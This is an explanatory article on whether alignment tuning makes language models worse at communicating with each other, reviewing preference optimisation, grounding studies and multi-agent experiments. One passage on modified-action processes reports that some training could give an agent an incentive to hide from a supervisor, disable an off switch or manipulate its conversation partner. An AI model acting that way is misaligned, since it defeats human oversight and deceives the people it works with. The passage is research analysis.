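# Does alignment tuning make language models poor at communicating with each other, and can fine-tuning or in-context learning repair it?

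## How chat models are trained and how they come to talk to each other

A chat model, such as ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini, is a language model (a program that produces text one small piece at a time) that its developer has trained further to hold conversations with people. Developers now also connect these models to each other. For example, one model splits up a job and writes instructions for several others, or a group of models shares a chat channel. Much of what they write is never read by a person. Their training relied heavily on which replies people liked, and one argument is that this has made them worse at informing each other.

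### The stages of training

Developers first train a chat model to predict text. Using a very large collection of text, they adjust the network's weights (the numbers that determine its output) until it gives high probability to the token, a word or part of one, that actually comes next. The result is a base model, which continues the text it is given, such as the opening of a recipe. If that text is a question, the model may write an answer or four more questions, because lists of questions are common on the web too. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, observed that predicting the next token of a web page is a different objective from following a user's instructions helpfully and safely.

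Their remedy, which produced InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, had three steps. In supervised fine-tuning, about 40 contractors wrote example answers, and the network learned to imitate them on roughly 13,000 prompts. Next, labellers ranked four to nine machine-written replies to each of about 33,000 prompts, and a second network, the reward model, learned to predict the rankings. Finally, in reinforcement learning, the chat model learned by trial and error from the scores the reward model gave its replies. Labellers preferred the replies of a tuned model with 1.3 billion parameters to those of the untuned GPT-3, which had 175 billion.

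Below, alignment tuning means all the further training that turns a base model into an assistant of this kind, and an instruction-tuned model is the result. This training has expanded since 2022. *Graph Engineering in the Era of LLM Agents* (2026), a survey, describes two changes. Methods such as Constitutional AI use a model, guided by written principles, to make some of the judgements that people used to make. More recently, reinforcement learning has shifted from preferences towards rewards that a computer can verify, such as a correct answer to a mathematics problem. *WildTrace* (2026) still lists supervised fine-tuning, preference optimisation and reinforcement learning as the three usual methods.

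The order of training stages varies a good deal. *Represented but misread* (2026) follows several open models through their training. OLMo 2 was trained on demonstrations, then preferences, then verifiable rewards. Apertus 1.5 went through reinforcement learning before preference training, with a final alignment stage after both. One branch of OLMo 3 skipped demonstrations and went straight from the base model to reinforcement learning. Base training can also have several stages. *Olmo 3* (2025) divides it into pretraining, midtraining and an extension to longer texts. According to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), Beam's developers trained one expert model for long practical tasks and another for alignment, then had a single model learn from both.

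A chat model is made by training a base model further on demonstrations, preferences and practice problems. If the chat model communicates worse than the base model, any of these could be responsible. The cleanest way to find out which is to compare matched checkpoints, which are versions of one model saved before and after a single training stage, on the same task. The developers of OLMo and Apertus publish such checkpoints. For the Gemma 3 and Qwen3 models, *Represented but misread* compares only the base model with the final one.

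### What preference optimisation changes

Preference optimisation trains a model on pairs of replies so that the preferred one becomes more likely and the other less likely. Its simplest form comes from Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, who showed that a developer can do without the separate reward model and train on the pairs directly. Take a prompt *x*, a preferred reply *y*₊ and a rejected reply *y*₋. The loss, the quantity that training pushes down, is

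$$L = -\log \sigma\left(\beta\left[\log\frac{\pi(y_+\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_+\mid x)} - \log\frac{\pi(y_-\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_-\mid x)}\right]\right)$$

Here π is the probability that the model being trained gives a reply, and π_ref is the probability that a frozen copy of the model from before this stage gives it. The function σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The constant β controls how closely the model stays to the frozen copy.

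Suppose somebody asks whether cooked rice can go in the freezer. One reply is "Yes, for about a month. Cool it quickly first." The other is "Rice is a staple in many countries, and people store it in many ways." The labeller picks the first. At the start the model and its frozen copy are identical, so both fractions equal 1, both logarithms equal 0, σ(0) is 0.5, and the loss is 0.69. After some training the model might give the first reply twice its old probability and the second reply half. With β at 0.5, the value inside σ is then also 0.69, σ gives 0.67, and the loss falls to 0.41. If the probabilities had moved the other way, the loss would have risen to 1.10. Each update makes the preferred reply more likely and the rejected one less likely, with a stronger effect for pairs that the model still ranks in the wrong order.

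The older method, which uses a reward model, has the same goal but is more complex. It maximises the predicted reward minus a penalty for drifting from the starting model. Both methods usually assume the Bradley-Terry model of choice, in which the chance that a person prefers one reply to another depends only on the difference between the replies' hidden scores.

The formula has no term for what happens after somebody reads the reply. It shifts the model towards whatever labellers favour in a reply, whether that is correctness, length or a confident tone. It would work just as well on pairs ordered by a different standard, such as how well a second model performed a task after reading each reply. Any harm from this stage would therefore have to come mainly from the choice of pairs, which a developer can change.

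### Conversational norms in the preference data

The best-known account of what people want from a reply comes from the philosopher Paul Grice, who treated conversation as cooperative and described the norms that cooperating speakers follow as four maxims. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2022) apply these maxims to chat systems in *In conversation with Artificial Intelligence*. The instructions that Ouyang and colleagues gave their labellers are close to Grice's maxims, though the published excerpt doesn't mention him.

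| Maxim | What a speaker should do | Nearest InstructGPT labelling instruction |
|---|---|---|
| Quantity | Give the information that the conversation needs, and not much more | Mark down long, rambling answers and repetition of the question |
| Quality | Avoid saying what you believe false or have too little evidence for | Reward accurate information; mark down invented details |
| Relation | Stay relevant | Reward an answer to the question the user meant, even if the wording was off |
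| Manner | Be clear, orderly and unambiguous | Reward clear language |

Labellers also had instructions to reward a request for clarification when the user's instruction was too confusing. Such a request is a grounding act, an utterance that builds or checks the conversation partners' shared knowledge.

The instructions in the table reward good conversation, but they governed the final evaluation of the models. Ouyang and colleagues report that when the same workforce labelled the training data, it put helpfulness to the user above truthfulness, so Grice's maxim of quality carried less weight in the data that shaped the model. *Language Models in Dialogue* (Miehling, Nagireddy and colleagues, 2024) gives an example from Google's LaMDA. When asked for its favourite island, the model sometimes replied, accurately, that it did not know, and labellers often marked the reply down. *The Polite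 Liar* (2025) argues more generally that training on human feedback does teach the maxims, but with the user's satisfaction as the test of whether a reply meets them.

The maxims also have no fixed content, which matters more directly for models that write to other models. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel stress that what counts as enough, or as relevant, changes with the setting and with what the listener already knows. The InstructGPT labellers settled borderline cases by imagining which answer they would want from a customer assistant. Only about 8% of the prompts in the ranking data were chat, and nearly half asked for a piece of writing. Such preference data records how much information suits a person reading one reply, which could be quite different from what suits a program that reads ten pages in seconds but knows nothing of the conversation before them.

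### How models exchange messages

An agent is a language model that uses tools, such as a web search or a file editor, in a loop until it has finished a task. Anthropic's guide *Building multi-agent systems* defines a multi-agent system roughly as a set of such models with separate conversation contexts and some code to coordinate them. A model works from the text in its own context, so whatever it needs from another model has to reach it in writing. The sender is the model that writes the message, and the receiver is the model that must act on it.

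In what is probably the most common arrangement, a lead model called the orchestrator divides a job and briefs subagents, each of which starts with little besides the brief. The brief usually arrives in the slot that the chat format reserves for a human user. Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system*, about a 2025 product, describes how this can go wrong. The lead model at first wrote short instructions such as "research the semiconductor shortage". One subagent researched the car industry's 2021 chip crisis, while two others duplicated each other's work on 2025 supply chains. The engineers concluded that a brief needs an objective, an output format, guidance on tools and sources, and clear limits to the task. Even so, the system beat a single agent by 90% on the company's internal research test.

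Alignment tuning may not have caused the problem in the semiconductor episode. A hurried manager might write the same brief, and the engineers had no base model to compare with. They largely fixed the problem by rewriting prompts.

Models also write to each other as peers. Anthropic's *Async Multi-Agent Orchestration with Claude* describes a version for programmers in which a central hub keeps an inbox for every agent. Commercial products put agents into the channels where people already work. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and colleagues, 2026) mentions Slack Code, which brings agents from several companies into a team's channels, and OpenAI's dots, which give each person an agent in a space shared with teammates. Working with peers seems to be harder. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) reports that agents work together efficiently when one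 can treat another as a tool with a defined input and output, but struggle when they must deal with each other as long-lived equals with their own goals.

In debate, a more formal arrangement, several models answer the same question, read each other's answers, and then criticize, defend or revise them, sometimes with another model as judge. In a simpler variant, one model produces work and a second checks it. Anthropic's *Multi-agent coordination patterns* lists this among the most widely used designs.

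The last form is easy to overlook because the sender and receiver may be the same model. An agent on a long job can fill up its context, and the developer may then clear it and start a new instance with a handover note. The drawback, as Anthropic points out in an article on software for long-running agents, is that the note has to contain enough of the state of the work for the next instance to continue. Handovers between different agents have the same weakness, and Anthropic compares them to a game of telephone, in which the message degrades at every step. In one experiment with a planner, an implementer, a tester and a reviewer, the agents used more tokens on coordination than on the work.

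Tuned models can still cooperate. In *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2*, Martin and colleagues (2026) had one lead agent and 999 helpers work on a computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which they finished in 28.7 hours. The helpers claimed tasks and left notes in a shared database, and they were prompted to check with the lead if a task was unclear. This is strong evidence against the claim that alignment tuning ruins communication outright. It is weaker evidence about ordinary conversation, because a proof checker caught every false step and the database recorded the state of the project. In the company's earlier attempts at the same theorem, agents had lost track of that state and stopped collaborating well.

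### Common ground, conventions and reference games

Researchers who want to measure communication, rather than the success of a whole project, borrow a few ideas from the study of human conversation. One is common ground, which is what the partners in a conversation know and know that they share. If one flatmate tells another to meet at "the usual place", both will go to the right café, but a visitor given the same message wouldn't know where to go. A new subagent has the same problem unless its brief tells it what the others know.

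A convention is a short expression that two partners settle on and reuse for the same thing. The flatmates may start by saying "the drawer next to the cooker that always sticks" and within a week say only "the sticky one". People do this without planning it, and it saves effort because their common ground has grown.

In a reference game, a sender describes one item from a set and a receiver must pick it out. For example, someone might phone home and describe which coat they want from a crowded rack. Researchers can measure how often the receiver picks correctly, how many words the sender uses, and whether the descriptions get shorter over repeated rounds as conventions form. The score does not depend on whether anyone enjoys reading the descriptions, so the game is a useful check on a model that learned from people's preferences.

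This raises the question of whether alignment tuning harms communication between models beyond what weak ability, lack of practice with other models or the limits of language would explain. If it does, a second question is whether developers can repair the harm. They could try in-context learning (where text in the prompt changes a model's behaviour without changing its weights), further training of one model or a whole team, or a different message format.

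## Why training for human approval might make models worse partners for each other

The argument that alignment tuning harms communication between models runs as follows:

1. Alignment tuning rewards what a human reader likes in a single reply.
2. A model that has to act on a message needs different things from it.
3. Tuning includes little practice with other models, so nothing corrects the mismatch.
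4. Therefore a tuned model is a suboptimal sender and receiver for other models.

A tuned model is "suboptimal" in the weak sense if better-designed training would have made it communicate better, and in the strong sense if tuning made it communicate worse than its base model. The three premises mostly support the weak sense, which is not very surprising, since base models haven't practised with other models either. Establishing the strong sense requires a comparison with the base model, which most of the evidence so far lacks.

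### Does tuning reward what human readers like?

Most of the evidence for the first premise concerns length, which is easy to count. In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) took models that had already learned from demonstrations and trained them further with a reward model and reinforcement learning. The average reply grew from 100 to 230 tokens when they used human ratings of answers to web questions, from 203 to 257 with upvotes on technical questions, and from 59 to 94 with machine-made preferences about dialogue.

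To see how much of the gain in reward came from longer replies, they sorted replies into bins 20 tokens wide and compared scores within each bin. A model that had improved in other ways should score higher than its earlier version at the same length. Such improvements accounted for only 2% of the gain on the web questions, 27% on dialogue, and 53% on the technical questions, where replies were already close to the length limit.

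Singhal and colleagues then replaced the reward model with a formula based only on length. With a target of 156 tokens, a reply of 78 tokens scored 0.5 and a reply of 156 scored 1. On web questions, language models standing in for human raters preferred replies from the model trained with this formula to the starting model's 56% of the time, compared with 58% for replies from the model trained with the ordinary reward model. *Loose lips sink ships* (2023) reports that a reward model trained on data about helpfulness and harmlessness also gave higher scores to longer replies.

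Reward models have changed since then. *One Bias After Another* (2026) tested five of them on school mathematics problems. An older model picked the correct answer 84% of the time when that answer was wordy, but 50% of the time, no better than guessing, when it was concise. All four newer models did better when the correct answer was concise. One with 8 billion parameters scored 85% on concise correct answers and 71% on wordy ones. *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) estimates how a reward model's score depends on length and corrects for it, and *Following Length Constraints in Instructions* (2024) describes how two popular benchmarks, AlpacaEval 2 and WildBench, added length penalties.

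Chat models still write more than they need to. Borisov, Gröger and colleagues (2026), in *Do Chatbot LLMs Talk Too Much?*, gave 76 of them 304 prompts for which a very short answer is enough, and counted the extra characters. Asked which planet is the largest, GPT-3.5-turbo named only the planet, while Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro and DeepSeek-v3.2 added its diameter and other facts. GPT-3.5-turbo had the lowest overall score, at 23 extra characters, compared with 87 for GPT-5.2. Among the 57 models with known release dates, newer ones were slightly wordier, but release date explains only about 4% of the variation (correlation 0.21).

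GPT-3.5-turbo, a chat model from the early period of training on human preferences, was the least wordy model tested. This suggests that such training doesn't make wordiness inevitable. Borisov and colleagues conclude that wordiness depends on how developers tune a model. But they tested no base models, so their results can't show whether tuning raised or lowered wordiness.

Answers can also get longer without human raters. In *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026), AI verifiers graded the replies during training, and the average answer to legal and financial questions grew from roughly 2,000 to about 4,900 tokens. The researchers could not tell whether the extra text was useful.

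One cause of verbosity may be the way training divides penalties among tokens. *RL in Name Only?* (2025) examines GRPO, a reinforcement learning method that scores several replies to the same prompt against their average and spreads each reply's reward or penalty evenly over its tokens. If a wrong answer gets a penalty of 1, each token of a 100-token answer gets 0.01, while each token of a 400-token answer gets only 0.0025. The model therefore learns to make its wrong answers longer. The order of training stages may matter too. *Ministral 3* (2026) suggests that its model and Qwen 3 differ in verbosity because only Qwen 3 had a stage of reinforcement learning on reasoning before its general stage.

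So the first premise was largely true of early preference training, at least for length. For current models, it is hard to say how much of the wordiness comes from training for human approval.

### Does a model reader need something different?

Suppose six agents share a chat channel and post a total of 30 messages during a job. At 120 words per message, each agent has 3,600 words to read, and the team reads 21,600. At 40 words per message, each has 1,200 to read, and the team reads 7,200. A person might skim the channel, but a model takes all of it into its context, leaving less room for the work.

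The extra 80 words are only harmful if they are useless. In Anthropic's research system, the brief about the semiconductor shortage failed because it was too short. If a 40-word message leaves out a file name and another agent repeats an hour of work, the team has lost more than it saved. A receiver probably needs a message suited to what it already knows, which could be longer or shorter than a human rater would like.

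Human and model readers may also differ less than the premise assumes. *Following Length Constraints in Instructions* reports that both tend to favour longer replies when they act as judges. But people benefit from shorter messages when they have to act on them. In *Success and Cost Elicit Convention Formation for Efficient Communication*, Vaduguru, Hua and colleagues (2025) had people play repeated reference games with photographs. Instruction-tuned Gemma 3 described the pictures well enough, but its descriptions never got shorter. The same people picked out pictures faster with a model that had learned to shorten its descriptions.

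This suggests a slightly different version of the second premise, in which what earns a message a good rating may differ from what makes it useful, whether the reader is a person or a model. Preference labels record only the rating. If this version is right, the same mismatch would affect people who use chat models for work, and training on preferences would be a problem for communication in general.

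A reward can also measure more directly how useful a reply is. *Small Reward Models via Backward Inference* (2026) scores a reply by how well another model can reconstruct the original instruction from it, so off-topic padding lowers the score. Models trained with this reward improved on all the benchmarks in the study, and their replies did not get noticeably longer.

### How much practice do models get with each other?

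The usual source for the third premise is *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* (2024), a long survey of open problems. According to the survey, it is unclear how single-agent training affects interactions between agents. Models get a great deal of pretraining and relatively little fine-tuning, so experience with other agents would probably make up a small fraction of their training data in the near future. They would have to rely on what they learned from pretraining text and on prompts and examples. The survey therefore recommends studying the dispositions and abilities that base models bring to such interactions, including the ability to negotiate and keep commitments.

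This forecast is from 2024 and may be out of date if developers now train models to write for other models, as some accounts of newer systems suggest. It is also little evidence of harm to communication between models. Pretraining text is full of people briefing, correcting and arguing with each other, so a model can learn a lot about conversation without ever interacting with another model.

Tuned models benefit a good deal from talking to each other. In a Stag Hunt, two players do best if both cooperate, but a player who cooperates alone does badly. *Communication Enables Cooperation in LLM Agents* (2025) found that models never cooperated in this game without messages, but cooperated 96.7% of the time when they could exchange a few words first. *Benchmarking Open-Ended Multi-Agent Coordination in Language Agents* (2026) used a harder environment and removed messages, memory and reasoning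 in turn. Removing messages caused the largest drop in coordination for both models tested, one each from Google's Gemini and Gemma families.

These results rule out a general inability to communicate. They are compatible with the weak sense of the conclusion, because communication can help even when it works badly. In a Stag Hunt, for example, players need only a few words to agree on the cooperative option.

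### What if the partner changes the message?

Nath, Graff and Krishnaswamy (2025), in *Collaborate, Deliberate, Evaluate*, turned the argument into a theorem. They start from the Markov decision process, the standard model of a task in reinforcement learning. At each step an agent observes a state, takes an action, receives a reward and moves to a new state. The agent's policy gives the probability of each action in each state. In a conversation, the state is the dialogue so far and an action is the agent's next utterance. The standard model assumes that the action the agent picks always takes effect.

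Langlois and Everitt (2021), in *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified*, dropped this assumption. In their modified-action process, something else can change the action first, such as a supervisor who overrides a robot or a fault in the robot's arm. Nath and colleagues put the conversation partner in this role. Let π^I(a′|s) be the probability that the agent says a′ in conversation s, and π^C(a|s,a′) the probability that the partner turns a′ into a. The probability that a is what actually takes effect is then

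$$P_A(a\mid s,\pi^I)=\sum_{a'}\pi^I(a'\mid s)\,\pi^C(a\mid s,a')$$

The sum runs over everything the agent might have said.

Their example is the Wason card task, a well-known logic puzzle. Four cards show D, A, 4 and 7, and each has a letter on one side and a number on the other. A group must test the rule that every card with a vowel has an even number on the back, turning over as few cards as possible. The answer is {A, 7}, because an odd number behind the A or a vowel behind the 7 would break the rule, while nothing behind the 4 could.

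Suppose one participant wants to turn over only the A and another wants the 4. An agent correctly suggests turning over an odd-numbered card but doesn't mention that they should leave the 4 alone. The group adds the 7 to the cards already proposed and settles on {A, 7, 4}, which is wrong because it isn't the smallest set that tests the rule.

An example with made-up numbers shows how this affects training. Suppose the agent proposes {A, 7} with probability 0.9 and {A, 4} with probability 0.1. The partner accepts {A, 4} as it stands, but turns {A, 7} into {A, 7, 4} 30% of the time. The group ends up with {A, 7} with probability 0.9 × 0.7 = 0.63. Even if training makes the agent propose {A, 7} every time, that probability rises only to 0.70. If the agent instead always said "A and 7, and leave the 4", and the partner kept to this 95% of the time, the probability would be 0.95. An agent that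 takes its partner into account should learn to add "leave the 4".

According to the theorem, preference optimisation doesn't teach the agent to do this. It produces a policy that chooses each utterance with a probability proportional to

$$e^{Q(s,a)/\beta}$$

where Q(s,a) is the value of saying a in conversation s, meaning the immediate reward plus the value of what can follow. The constant β controls how strongly the policy favours the best option. The values solve the equations for the process in which nobody changes the agent's words, so the policy is optimal only if that is how the conversation works.

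The proof has four steps. First, direct preference optimisation (DPO) and a close relative, identity preference optimisation (IPO), both lead to policies of this form. Second, the result carries over from single tokens to whole utterances. Third, the training updates depend on the probabilities the model gives to the recorded replies, not on the partner's behaviour π^C. Fourth, Langlois and Everitt had already proved that policies which solve the standard equations behave as if nobody modified their actions. The theorem is stated for a whole family of preference methods, but the appendix proves it only for IPO and DPO.

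The third step is weaker than it looks because the partner can still influence training through the choice of preference pairs. Nath and colleagues built their own training data in roughly this way, using scores that depended partly on the partner's response. The theorem is therefore most relevant to ordinary chat data, where labellers judge a reply by reading it.

The theorem also applies to human partners as much as to models. People misunderstand, resist and reinterpret what others say, and the paper's definition explicitly allows the partner to be a person. If the theorem explains why tuned models are poor partners for each other, it also predicts that they are poor partners for people. The theorem doesn't involve a base model either, and a base model has no particular reason to be optimal in the modified process.

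An agent that ignores modification of its actions has no incentive to hide from a supervisor or disable an off switch, which Langlois and Everitt presented as a safety property. Training that directly maximises the reward after modification creates that incentive. In conversation, a model trained on what its partner ends up doing might learn to be clearer, but it might also learn to manipulate its partner.

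### The role-play experiments

Nath and colleagues also tested how well different training methods work in group conversations. They trained agents to prompt a group to slow down and reconsider a point its members disagreed on, without giving the answer. One task was the Wason puzzle. In the other, the Weights Task, three participants use a balance scale to work out the weights of five coloured blocks, knowing only that the red one weighs 10 grams.

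GPT-4o generated the training data by playing both the intervening agent and the participants. At each turn it wrote several possible interventions, played out the response to each and scored them from 1 to 10. The best and worst interventions formed a preference pair. This gave 6,000 pairs for the Wason task, which the researchers expanded to 68,618 by swapping vowels for other vowels and numbers for others of the same parity. The Weights Task had 56,689 pairs. Two students judged 50 pairs from each task without seeing the scores. They agreed closely on the Wason pairs and moderately on the Weights Task pairs.

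The team trained six versions of Llama 3 8B Instruct. Two learned by imitation, one from single interventions (supervised fine-tuning) and one from whole dialogues (behaviour cloning). Three learned from preferences using standard methods: DPO, IPO, and PPO, the older kind of reinforcement learning with a reward model. The sixth used the team's own method, the Frictional Agent Alignment Framework (FAAF). Each version then had 50 ten-turn conversations per task with copies of GPT-4o-mini as the other participants. In the "modified" setting, participants were prompted to pretend to accept the agent's suggestions while keeping to their original reasoning.

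| Training method | Wason: fully correct, standard / modified | Wason: partial credit, standard / modified | Weights: shared facts adjusted for errors, standard / modified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 35.5% / 28.3% | 80.6% / 70.2% | 3.6 / 3.5 |
| Behaviour cloning | 36.9% / 47.4% | 81.2% / 80.9% | 4.8 / 3.8 |
| PPO | 40.9% / 38.2% | 76.7% / 76.3% | 3.3 / 4.5 |
| DPO | 41.8% / 42.8% | 83.1% / 79.4% | 4.9 / 5.3 |
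| IPO | 35.2% / 39.1% | 82.5% / 77.4% | 3.3 / 3.6 |
| FAAF | 48.5% / 52.6% | 85.1% / 84.4% | 4.6 / 7.8 |

FAAF did best on the Wason task in both settings, and clearly best on the Weights Task in the modified setting. DPO and behaviour cloning were slightly ahead on this measure in the standard Weights Task. Groups with the DPO agent tended to agree quickly on more things, including more wrong ones. In the standard Weights Task, an average of 17% of their shared beliefs were wrong at each turn, compared with 7% for groups with the FAAF agent.

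It is less clear whether these numbers support the theorem. If DPO and IPO do poorly because they don't account for modification, their results should get worse when partners modify more. Their partial-credit scores on the Wason task fell by 4 and 5 points, but their shares of fully correct answers did not fall, and both methods did slightly better on the Weights Task. Supervised fine-tuning, which the theorem doesn't cover, had the biggest drop on the Wason task.

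The modified setting may have been a weak test. In the Wason task, the prompt that told participants to pretend still told them to include the agent's suggestions in their reasoning if relevant, and the instruction to pretend was absent from the final turn, when they submitted their answer. Nath and colleagues found it somewhat surprising that groups could reach more agreement when told to resist. They suggest that participants kept rephrasing the same points until they converged.

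FAAF's advantage probably has another source as well. Its loss is

$$L_{\text{FAAF}}=\left(\frac{1}{2\beta}-(\Delta R+\Delta R')\right)^2$$

averaged over the pairs. Here ΔR is the quantity in square brackets in the DPO loss, computed with a description of the group's current disagreement in the prompt, and ΔR′ is the same quantity without that description. Neither term involves the partner's reinterpretation, so by the reasoning of the theorem FAAF should ignore it too. The second term helps the model learn which disagreements matter, and this seems a more likely reason for its success than robustness to modification.

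The experiments compare ways of training an already tuned model for a particular role, and show that the choice of method matters a good deal for how well a group does. The main limitation for the larger argument is that all the agents in the table and their partners started from instruction-tuned models, so the experiments can't show that ordinary alignment tuning made the model a worse partner.

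### Rival explanations and how to separate them

When two tuned models misunderstand each other, tuning is one possible cause and weak ability is another. *Embodied Multi-Agent Coordination by Aligning World Models Through Dialogue* (2026) measured whether talking gave agents a more similar picture of their surroundings than exploring in silence did. Overall, talking made their pictures less similar, with a score of −0.15 in one condition. The score was +0.19 when counting only content grounded in what the agents had observed. Invented details cancelled out the benefit of accurate ones. When messages were free, the agents talked more but didn't succeed more often.

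Models could communicate poorly with each other even if tuning did no harm, either because they lack practice or because human language is a poor medium for them. Zhou, Feng and colleagues (2025) argue for the second explanation in *Why do AI agents communicate in human language?* These causes can also overlap with tuning. Invented details look like a failure of ability, but tuning may have contributed to them if labellers rewarded confident answers over honest ones.

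The explanations make different predictions about how matched checkpoints would compare.

| If the main cause is ... | then on the same exchange ... |
|---|---|
| Preference training | Performance falls after the preference stage in particular |
| Another tuning stage | Performance falls after that stage |
| Weak ability | The base model does as badly or worse, and stronger models do better |
| Lack of practice | Base and tuned models both do badly, and both improve with practice |
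| Natural language | Every checkpoint hits a similar limit until the message format changes |

A good test would also vary the sender and receiver separately, because comparing a pair of base models with a pair of tuned ones can't show which role tuning harmed. Suppose two base models succeed in a reference game 70% of the time. If a tuned sender with a base receiver succeeds 60% of the time, and a base sender with a tuned receiver succeeds 69% of the time, then tuning has mainly harmed sending.

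Base models are hard to test fairly. Vaduguru and colleagues found that without an example game, base Gemma 3 wrote very long descriptions that sometimes had nothing to do with the picture. Base Pixtral often failed to stop until they used examples to teach it a special end marker. A careless researcher would conclude that tuning makes models concise, when the experiment had only measured whether the model understood the format. The base and tuned checkpoints should therefore get the same examples.

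*Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* (2026) handles a related problem in testing whether tuning creates the tendency to agree with a stated opinion. Base models have no chat template, the markup that separates the user's turns from the model's, so the researchers gave them the prompts as plain text. To make sure that wording didn't explain the difference between the base and tuned models, they also ran the tuned model with its template but with the base model's phrasing.

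The mechanism was already present in the base model, and tuning strengthened it. Attention heads are the parts of a network that carry information from one place in the text to another. The ten strongest early heads had an average effect of 0.051 in the base model and 0.116 in the tuned model. The parts that retrieve the answer had hardly changed. If this extends to opinions from other models, a tuned receiver might retrieve the right answer as well as before but still give more weight to a wrong message. Tuning would then have harmed how the model handles messages it receives, which evidence about length can't show.

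Tuning has helped in other comparisons. *Traces of Social Competence in Large Language Models* (2026) compared base, instruction-tuned and reasoning versions of models on false-belief tests, which check whether a model can track someone's mistaken belief. Instruction tuning and reasoning training both improved accuracy. One possible reason is that a model rewarded for helpful answers has to work out what the user knows and wants, much as a sender has to work out what its receiver doesn't know. The models didn't communicate with each other in these tests, but the results make it less likely that tuning damages their ability to take another's perspective.

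## Whether models establish common ground before they act

A model that can work out what its partner knows may still fail to check that they both mean the same thing. People do this checking, which researchers call grounding, all the time. Some studies of grounding in language models count the questions and acknowledgements in the models' replies. Others give two models a task in which each has only part of the information and test whether they succeed.

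### How partners establish common ground

Suppose two people are carrying a sofa up a staircase, facing each other, and the one below calls "turn it left". Grounding this instruction takes up to four steps:

1. One partner presents something ("turn it left").
2. The other gives evidence of how they understood it, such as a question ("my left or yours?"), an acknowledgement, or the right next move.
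3. If the evidence reveals a problem, the partners repair it ("yours").
4. The other partner accepts ("OK"), and both can now rely on the instruction.

*Knowing the User Is Not Knowing What We Established* (2026) summarises the theory behind these steps, developed by Herbert Clark and his colleagues. A contribution enters common ground only once the partners have enough evidence that both have understood and accepted it. According to *A Benchmark to Assess Common Ground in Human-AI Collaboration* (2026), people usually look for positive evidence and don't treat a lack of complaints as enough. How much evidence they need depends on the task. *Is That Clear?* (2026) stresses that partners only need to understand each other well enough for the purpose at hand, and that this understanding doesn't guarantee that what follows is correct.

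If the person at the top of the stairs assumes common ground and turns to their own left, the sofa jams. Both people think they followed the instruction, so neither knows at first what went wrong. Agents make this kind of mistake too. *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) found 456 records of agents' work that contained a failure to communicate or deliberate. The agents interpreted the task or its terms differently in 98 of them, whereas an agent failed to pass on relevant information clearly in only 29.

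Agents can also reach a bad joint result for reasons other than a grounding failure. *What Must LLM Agents Communicate?* (2026) points out that a message may have left out essential details, an agent may never have sent its evidence, or the receiver may have misused evidence that arrived intact.

### An early test of whether tuning is the cause

In *Grounding Gaps in Language Model Generations*, Shaikh, Gligorić and colleagues (2023) counted three grounding acts. A clarification checks what the partner meant ("did you mean...?"). An acknowledgement signals understanding ("I see") and was counted only if the message did nothing else. A follow-up question asks for more information about something the partner said.

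They took 100 written conversations from each of three collections, covering emotional support, English lessons and attempts to persuade someone to donate to charity. For each message from the supporter, teacher or persuader, they gave GPT-3.5 the real conversation up to that point and had it write its own version. GPT-4 then labelled the grounding acts in the human and machine messages.

| Share of messages with the act | GPT-3.5 | Human |
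|---|---|---|
| Emotional support: follow-up | 10.8% | 27.9% |
| Emotional support: acknowledgement | 1.1% | 12.9% |
| Emotional support: clarification | 0% | 3.1% |
| Lessons: follow-up | 11.6% | 12.0% |
| Lessons: acknowledgement | 5.7% | 16.6% |
| Lessons: clarification | 0.6% | 3.8% |
| Persuasion: follow-up | 1.7% | 8.2% |
| Persuasion: acknowledgement | 1.8% | 6.1% |
| Persuasion: clarification | 0% | 0.3% |

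Shaikh and colleagues put the average shortfall at 77.5%, but not all of it would matter between two models. They read a sample of cases in which the human supporter had used a grounding act and GPT-3.5 had not. Among the cases they could classify, the missing act was an empathetic acknowledgement in 44% and a clarification in 17%. When one model briefs another, leaving out a clarification such as "which folder do you mean?" could do much more harm than leaving out "that must be hard".

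To find the cause, they trained Mistral 7B, an open model, first on demonstrations and then with DPO, saving ten checkpoints in each stage. They mainly used Cohen's κ to measure how closely the model's grounding acts matched the human supporter's, turn by turn. On their scale, 100 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. Two counsellors who independently wrote the next message in the same conversations reached about 36 for follow-ups and 29 for acknowledgements.

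Training on demonstrations had no clear effect on κ. κ fell for all three acts as DPO training went on, with correlations of −0.70 for follow-ups, −0.89 for acknowledgements and −0.78 for clarifications.

Preference optimisation made the timing of Mistral's grounding acts less human but did not make them rarer overall. Follow-ups fell from 20.0% of messages in the demonstration-trained version to 16.0% in the DPO version, while acknowledgements rose from 12.1% to 19.1% and clarifications from 0.5% to 0.9%.

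Shaikh and colleagues also tested versions of Llama 7B that other researchers had trained on human feedback. This comparison is more useful for judging whether such training does harm, because it includes the base model.

| Llama 7B, emotional support | Base | Demonstrations | Then DPO | Then PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Follow-ups: rate / κ | 15.6% / 18.2 | 15.2% / 19.1 | 11.2% / 12.1 | 12.1% / 13.2 |
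| Acknowledgements: rate / κ | 15.3% / 22.8 | 16.7% / 28.6 | 16.1% / 18.2 | 14.1% / 19.5 |
| Clarifications: rate / κ | 3.0% / 14.5 | 2.2% / 14.4 | 2.1% / 5.2 | 2.6% / 6.5 |

After either kind of preference training, the model matched human timing less well than its base model did on all three acts. This is direct evidence that tuning is "suboptimal" in the strong sense, meaning that it makes a model worse than it was before. The pattern is again weaker for how often the model used each act. Follow-ups became clearly rarer during preference training, but most of the drop in clarifications came earlier, during training on demonstrations, and PPO partly reversed that drop.

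The clarification figures also rest on few cases. The 100 support conversations contain roughly 1,100 supporter turns, so clarifications fell from about 33 (3.0%) to about 23 (2.1%).

The preference data may explain the change. In UltraFeedback, the dataset used for Mistral, 13.8% of the preferred replies contained a question, compared with 18.4% of the rejected ones. Those preferences are synthetic, so direct human approval can't explain the change in Mistral. The cause seems to be that judges, human or not, rate each reply on its own. They don't see what a question leads to, so it rarely looks like the better answer.

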